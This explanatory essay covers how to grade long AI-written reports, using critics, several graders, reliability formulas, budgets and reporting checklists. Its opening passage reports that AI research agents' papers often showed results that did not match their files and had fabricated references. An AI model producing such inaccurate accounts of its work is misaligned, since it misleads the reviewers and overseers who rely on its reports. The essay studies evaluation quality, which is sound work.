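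The tool was even less dependable on papers by AI agents. It gave one agent's 39 papers an average of 5.45, about the same as the average human submission. When other AI reviewers could inspect the code and logs as well as the text, that agent's average fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues checked the records themselves and found that 31% of the agent's papers reported results that didn't match the files, and 36% had fabricated references. They concluded that none of the 117 papers by the three agents they tested was good enough for a leading conference.

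Part of the fall could come from the change of reviewers. Still, a second reader who has only the finished text will share the first reader's blind spots. Fujimura's system also gives the reviewer the study's records. One AI model carries out a study, a second acts as critic and challenges its choice of question, and a third acts as reviewer and repeats the calculations from the records before the first revises the paper. In all five runs, the critic's comments changed how the study made its comparisons and measurements, and the reviewer found problems of interpretation. But only AI reviewers judged the final papers, so the experiment doesn't show that experts would have approved of the changes.

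### Combining a critic with a careful reader

The value of an AI critic depends on whether graders keep looking for flaws after reading the ones it lists. Suppose 100 reports each contain one decisive flaw, and a grader working alone catches 50 of the flaws. With a critic, she confirms 90% of the flaws it flags. She also catches half of the flaws it missed if she keeps reading for herself, but only a tenth if she relies on the list.

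| | Critic flags 60 flaws | Critic flags 40 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Grader keeps reading carefully | 74 caught | 66 caught |
| Grader relies on the list | 58 caught | 42 caught |

A grader who relies on the weaker critic's list catches fewer flaws than she would alone. This matters most for flaws in the report as a whole, which a critic that works passage by passage is least likely to flag.

The grader should read the report and record a verdict before seeing the AI critic's list of criticisms. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision first reduced over-reliance. The list should give passages and sources but no overall grade. A manager can test whether graders check the list by adding two plausible but false criticisms. The manager can also plant flaws in the report that the critic is known to miss, then compare how often graders catch them with and without the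 critic's help.

A critic's list of flaws can mislead a grader even if every item on it is correct. Suppose a critic finds 14 flaws in the water-mains report, including a wrong unit, two missing sources and an outdated interest rate, and the model corrects them all. The report is now more accurate, and a grader who has seen every listed flaw fixed may feel sure of it. But the report still recommends replacing every pipe, which its evidence doesn't support.

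An organiser can ask the critic whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, and a good critic may notice that the recommendation and the evidence cover different pipes. Other failures don't appear in any particular passage. Every sentence may be true, and the recommendation may follow from them, but the report may have compared only ways of replacing pipes when the city could have cut most of its losses by lowering the water pressure at night.

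The critic could instead write the best case against the recommendation. That case might raise that alternative, but it might also persuade the grader to reject good advice. In Jain's study, raters who saw opposing arguments about a sentence did no better than raters without help. After checking the critic's points, the grader still has to return to the whole report and decide whether the council should act on it.

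## Deciding how many graders to use and how far to trust them

A grader who has read the whole water-mains report and checked the critic's points gives it a six, but an equally careful colleague might give it an eight. The number of graders worth using depends on why their grades differ.

### Where the differences come from

Suppose many graders each grade many policy reports. The shares in this table are invented, but they will serve for the calculations below.

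| Source of variation | Example | Share | Effect of adding graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the report | The evidence supports one recommendation but not another | 30% | None, since grades should reflect this |
| Severity | A grader marks everything a point low | 10% | Averages out |
| Taste | An engineer forgives a thin financing section that annoys an accountant | 40% | Averages out |
| Chance | A tired grader misses a page | 20% | Averages out |

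In the NeurIPS 2014 scores, quality accounted for a larger share of the variation and severity for a similar share. Cortes and Lawrence couldn't separate taste from chance there because each reviewer scored a paper only once. The distinction between taste and chance matters if an organiser is considering having one trusted grader read a report three times. Rereading reduces the effect of chance but not of the grader's severity or taste, so quality would account for only 35% of the variation in the average grade, compared with 56% if three different graders each read the report once.

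Severity does no harm to a ranking if the same graders read every report, but it does matter for a pass mark. Statisticians therefore distinguish relative reliability (for putting reports in order) from absolute reliability (for the grade itself). *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives general formulas, which for k graders per report reduce to

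relative reliability = quality / (quality + (taste + chance) / k)

absolute reliability = quality / (quality + (severity + taste + chance) / k)

With three graders and the shares above, the relative figure is 0.60 and the absolute figure is 0.56. Correcting for each grader's known severity brings the absolute figure closer to the relative one.

Adding graders doesn't remove an error they all share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both pick papers by counting their references. The committees would agree, but their choices would still be arbitrary. A calculation based on agreement also counts shared error as part of the "quality" share. For example, 10 of the 30 percentage points could come from a shared liking for fluent prose that has nothing to do with quality.

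| Graders | Apparent reliability | Share of variation from real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

### What another grader is worth

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average grade:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader, k is the number of graders and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.3, three graders give 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. Solving for k shows how many graders a target requires:

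k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the organiser needs 0.56 / 0.06 = 9.3 graders, which rounds up to ten. If each spends 45 minutes on the report, together they spend 7.5 hours grading a single output.

| Graders | Reliability | Hours per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 15 |

The formula assumes that graders are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that the organiser averages their grades. The value of r also has to come from outputs that differ in quality about as much as the new ones do.

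An r of 0.3 is realistic for expert readers. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34. But the figure can be far lower. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimate that ratings of overall impact have a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with 12, which implies an r of only about 0.08. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 48 reviewers.

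The NIH had eventually funded all these proposals, so they may have been too similar in quality for reviewers to separate them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that measured reliability will often be zero when reviewers compare only proposals of similar quality. The same could happen with 50 water-mains reports from one good model. If the spread in their quality were half as wide as in the example above, the quality variance would fall to a quarter, r would drop from 0.3 to about 0.1, and ten graders together would reach a reliability of only 0.52.

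The formula also promises too much when graders influence one another, as reviewers on the same NeurIPS committee may have done.

The closest match to grading a policy report is a study of intelligence analysis. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people with experience of marking essays grade 64 analytic reports on invented problems, using eight criteria from the US intelligence community's rubric. The raters first trained for two hours, grading sample reports and discussing their differences, then worked alone under supervision for four days. Reliability was 0.37 for one rater, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. The formula gives almost the same values, but this doesn't test it, because the figures for one rater and fifteen come from the same estimated variances.

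Dropping one criterion, on the use of charts and other visual information, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76. Doubling the panel to six raters would have raised it to 0.77. The researchers chose which criterion to drop after seeing the results, so the gain may be smaller on new reports. Still, rewriting an unclear question takes much less work than doubling the panel. If better instructions raise the reliability of a single grader from 0.3 to 0.5, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes four graders and three hours of grading per output instead of ten graders and 7.5 hours.

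Reliability describes how well grades separate many reports, but a council with only one report needs to know how far its average grade might be off. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and r is 0.3, the average of three has a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, and the average of ten about ±0.8. So if three graders give the water-mains report an average of 6.5 and the pass mark is 6, the council can't conclude from the average alone that the report is good enough to pass, and would learn more from the graders' reasons.

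### More outputs or more graders per output

A developer who wants to know which of two models writes better reports needs accurate average grades, but not an accurate grade for each report. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this with professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Agreement between two translators' rankings of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged only 0.29 on one English–Chinese document but 0.85 when the rankings covered all the documents both had graded.

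If n reports from a model each get k grades, then

variance of the model's average = quality variance / n + error variance / (n × k)

The total number of gradings, n × k, depends on the budget. Once the budget is fixed, the last term stays the same however the organiser divides the gradings, while the first term shrinks as n grows. So one grade per report is best. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 and a budget of 300 gradings per model (225 hours), the results look like this:

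| Graders per report | Reports per model | Margin of error for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | ±0.24 points |
| 3 | 100 | ±0.30 points |
| 10 | 30 | ±0.46 points |

Riley and colleagues found the same pattern by repeatedly drawing small studies from their nearly 140,000 ratings. Rankings were consistently more repeatable when each document received one rating than when half as many documents received two each.

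The calculation treats every grading error as independent, but one person usually grades many reports. A strict grader who gets mostly one model's reports will lower that model's score. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all the systems' outputs on a given input to the same rater, which roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning outputs to raters freely. Their raters were experts. An earlier study they cite, which used crowd workers, concluded that an accurate score for a single item took at least 15 ratings.

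A developer can also use a power analysis to calculate in advance how many reports it needs. If each report gets one grade and the grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the developer needs about 142 reports from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap between them. Grading all 284 reports at 45 minutes each takes 213 hours.

Budgets from studies of short texts are a poor guide to the time needed to grade long reports. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, budgets 14,400 human judgements for 12 systems, which takes 576 hours at 25 judgements an hour. In the same time, graders could complete 768 readings of long reports, or 64 per system, and the margin of error for the difference between two systems would be about ±0.5 points. The plan fixes the budget first and then cuts the samples to fit, reducing the number of repeated answers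 first and the number of systems later. That order makes even more sense for long reports.

Using more graders per output can be better than grading more outputs when the aim is to match the human grade of each item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between models that predict how people rate online posts for qualities such as offensiveness. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per post could give more repeatable results than fewer ratings of more posts. A model's score depends on how close it comes to people's average rating of each post, so an inaccurate average makes the comparison less reliable. The same problem arises when a developer checks an automated judge against human grades of individual reports, though 100 readings of the water-mains report would take 75 hours.

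Homan's simulation ignored who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits across items. By one measure, the best number of raters per item then rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

Expensive outputs also favour extra graders. The best number per output is roughly

k = √((error variance / quality variance) × (cost of an output / cost of a grading))

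A model can write a policy report for a few dollars at most, so one grader is enough for ranking. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each had $3,000 in API credits to write one paper. If a review costs $840 (14 hours at $60 an hour) and r is 0.3, the formula gives about three reviewers per paper.

Even a developer who collects one grade per report should have a second person grade a random sample of perhaps 50 reports, because the developer can't estimate r without second grades.

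### When graders disagree

When two graders disagree, an organiser can ask a third person to adjudicate. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with fewer readings. If two graders agree on 70% of reports, only 30% need a third reading, for an average of 2.3 readings per report. The result matches a majority vote only if the adjudicator reads the report before seeing the other two verdicts. An adjudicator who starts from the graders' written reasons may decide better, especially if one grader overlooked a page, but the third vote is then no longer independent.

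The organiser should keep each grader's original verdict, even after disagreements are settled. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, pairs drawn from 32 trained annotators classified papers, and a reviewer from outside the pair settled disagreements. The published data include both annotators' choices wherever the project logged a disagreement. The annotators had agreed on the main category 89.8% of the time. Fifteen free-text fields show perfect agreement, but according to the survey, this is only because the annotators entered that text by consensus. Someone who saw only the final entries could have mistaken that agreement for reliability.

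Adjudication makes less sense when graders understand the report equally well but value different things. The council should then see the spread of grades. With three graders, the simplest way is to print all three, such as "4, 7, 9", because the average of 6.7 doesn't show how far apart they are. With hundreds of reports, a summary measure is more practical. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses several, including the share of grader pairs who gave different labels. It also tries merging "strongly prefer" with "slightly prefer" before measuring disagreement, so that differences in emphasis don't count.

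If different kinds of reader give different verdicts, the organiser should keep each group's verdicts separate. Suppose three engineers give the water-mains report a four and three residents give it an eight. The average is six, which matches neither group's score, and adding two more such residents would raise it to 6.5 without any change in the report. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes panels that represent people's preferences from panels that stand in for a correct answer nobody has. The residents represent preferences if the city wants to know whether the public will accept the plan. The engineers stand in for a correct answer when they judge whether the pipes will fail, so if they disagree about that, some of them are wrong.

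Sometimes agreement is so low that the organiser should stop and rewrite the question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team who labelled 90 items from abstracts. The researchers concluded they couldn't validate any judge, human or model, against such labels. They plan to use fewer labels with checkable conditions, and to measure human agreement before scoring any judge. A council could do the same on a small scale. If its graders can't agree whether a report is "useful", it might instead ask whether they would approve the first year's spending based on the report.

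### Testing validity without an answer key

High reliability allows a panel's grades to be valid but doesn't show that they are. If the panel's errors are unrelated to later events, its grades can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.56 allows a correlation of up to 0.75, and a reliability of 0.2 allows one of up to 0.45, though the actual correlation may be much lower.

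One test is to compare grades with what happened later. The NeurIPS scores of accepted papers had no detectable correlation with citations. But Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, in which better review scores consistently went with more successful research, measured by publications, citations and patents. With so many grants, even a weak relationship would show up clearly. Scores can therefore be somewhat informative across thousands of proposals even when their reliability on single proposals is low, as in Forscher's study.

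Outcomes such as citations can also reflect the wrong quality. Among accepted NeurIPS papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations (a correlation of 0.25), ahead of their rating of the paper's likely impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. A grading system tuned to predict citations might therefore reward clarity more than sound results.

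The outcome for the water mains may take decades to appear. The council can test the graders sooner by having them judge old reports from other cities, with names and dates removed, and comparing the grades with what those cities later learned. This test needs many reports, because with only 40, even a correlation of 0.3 between grades and outcomes could be due to chance.

An independent, deeper review is usually more practical. Suppose a developer has 200 policy reports, each with three grades. It picks 20 at random and gives each to a specialist, who spends three days rerunning the calculations and looking for missing evidence without seeing the grades. This takes 480 hours. Raising the panel from three graders to ten on all 200 reports would take 1,050 hours and would not reveal an error that all the graders share. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* advises managers to get true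 labels for at least a sample of items when a correct answer exists.

The sample should include rejected reports, or the developer won't learn how many good ones its graders turn down. The specialists who check it should not have written the guideline or trained under it. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often graders are wrong. If the specialists find that 5 of 20 accepted reports are unsound, the true share of accepted reports that are unsound could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. But if most of the five share a fault, such as a cost comparison that omits repairs, the developer knows what to change in the guideline.

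### What published studies report

Readers can judge a study's grades only if the researchers explain how they collected them, and most explain little. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. All the papers used people to evaluate long-form text, including dialogue, summaries and stories but not translation or code. The researchers checked each paper against 20 reporting criteria and gave credit for any relevant information, even if it was insufficient.

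The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria. Only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Among papers that gave the number of graders, the median was three. Only 46% of papers reported agreement between graders, and 22% described a procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot study. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

The median sample was 170 outputs. If these are split evenly between two models and each output gets one grade, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the gap between the models must be at least 0.64 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. When r is 0.3, three graders give a reliability of 0.56 only if all three grade every output. If they divide the outputs among themselves, each grade is only as reliable as a single grader's.

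These figures cover only what papers reported, so some researchers may have trained their graders without mentioning it. Mei and colleagues also tested their own reliability on only five papers, where their contributors agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51). An example reporting paragraph later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for such questions. Individual percentages may therefore be somewhat off, but errors of that size wouldn't change the overall picture.

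These reporting gaps matter more now that researchers use human grades to validate automated judges. Half of the papers used a language model as a judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that checked such judges against people.

Their 20 criteria fit into a short checklist. The percentages show how many papers reported each item.

| Question to answer | What to report |
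|---|---|
| What did graders judge, and why? | Qualities judged (98%), reasons for choosing them (52%), earlier work behind the choice (26%) |
| What did they see? | Guidelines (52%), grading interface (28%) |
| Who were they? | Number (77%), background (71%), recruitment platform (35%), entry requirements (14%) |
| On what terms did they work? | Pay (29%), ethics review (11%) |
| How much did they grade? | Number of outputs (85%), power analysis (0%) |
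| How did the organiser control quality? | Training or other procedures (22%), removal of bad grades (6%) |
| How far did they agree? | Agreement (46%), number of outputs behind that figure (17%), how the organiser settled disagreements (30%) |
| How certain is the result? | Standard error or similar measure (10%), limitations (18%) |

Not every item applies to every study. For long outputs, researchers should add how many people graded each output, how long they took, whether they read all of it, and what they thought before any discussion. Most of this fits into a paragraph. For the water-mains report, it might read:

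> Three civil engineers and two utility economists each read the full report and decided whether a reasonable council should act on it. We recruited them through professional associations and paid them $60 an hour. They practised on two other reports, took 90 to 140 minutes, and gave written reasons before seeing anyone else's. Three would have accepted the report with corrections and two would have rejected it. After discussion, one engineer switched to rejection because the cost estimate covers pipes that the evidence doesn't show to be failing. None of the graders had worked in this city. The guideline and all ten verdicts are in the appendix.
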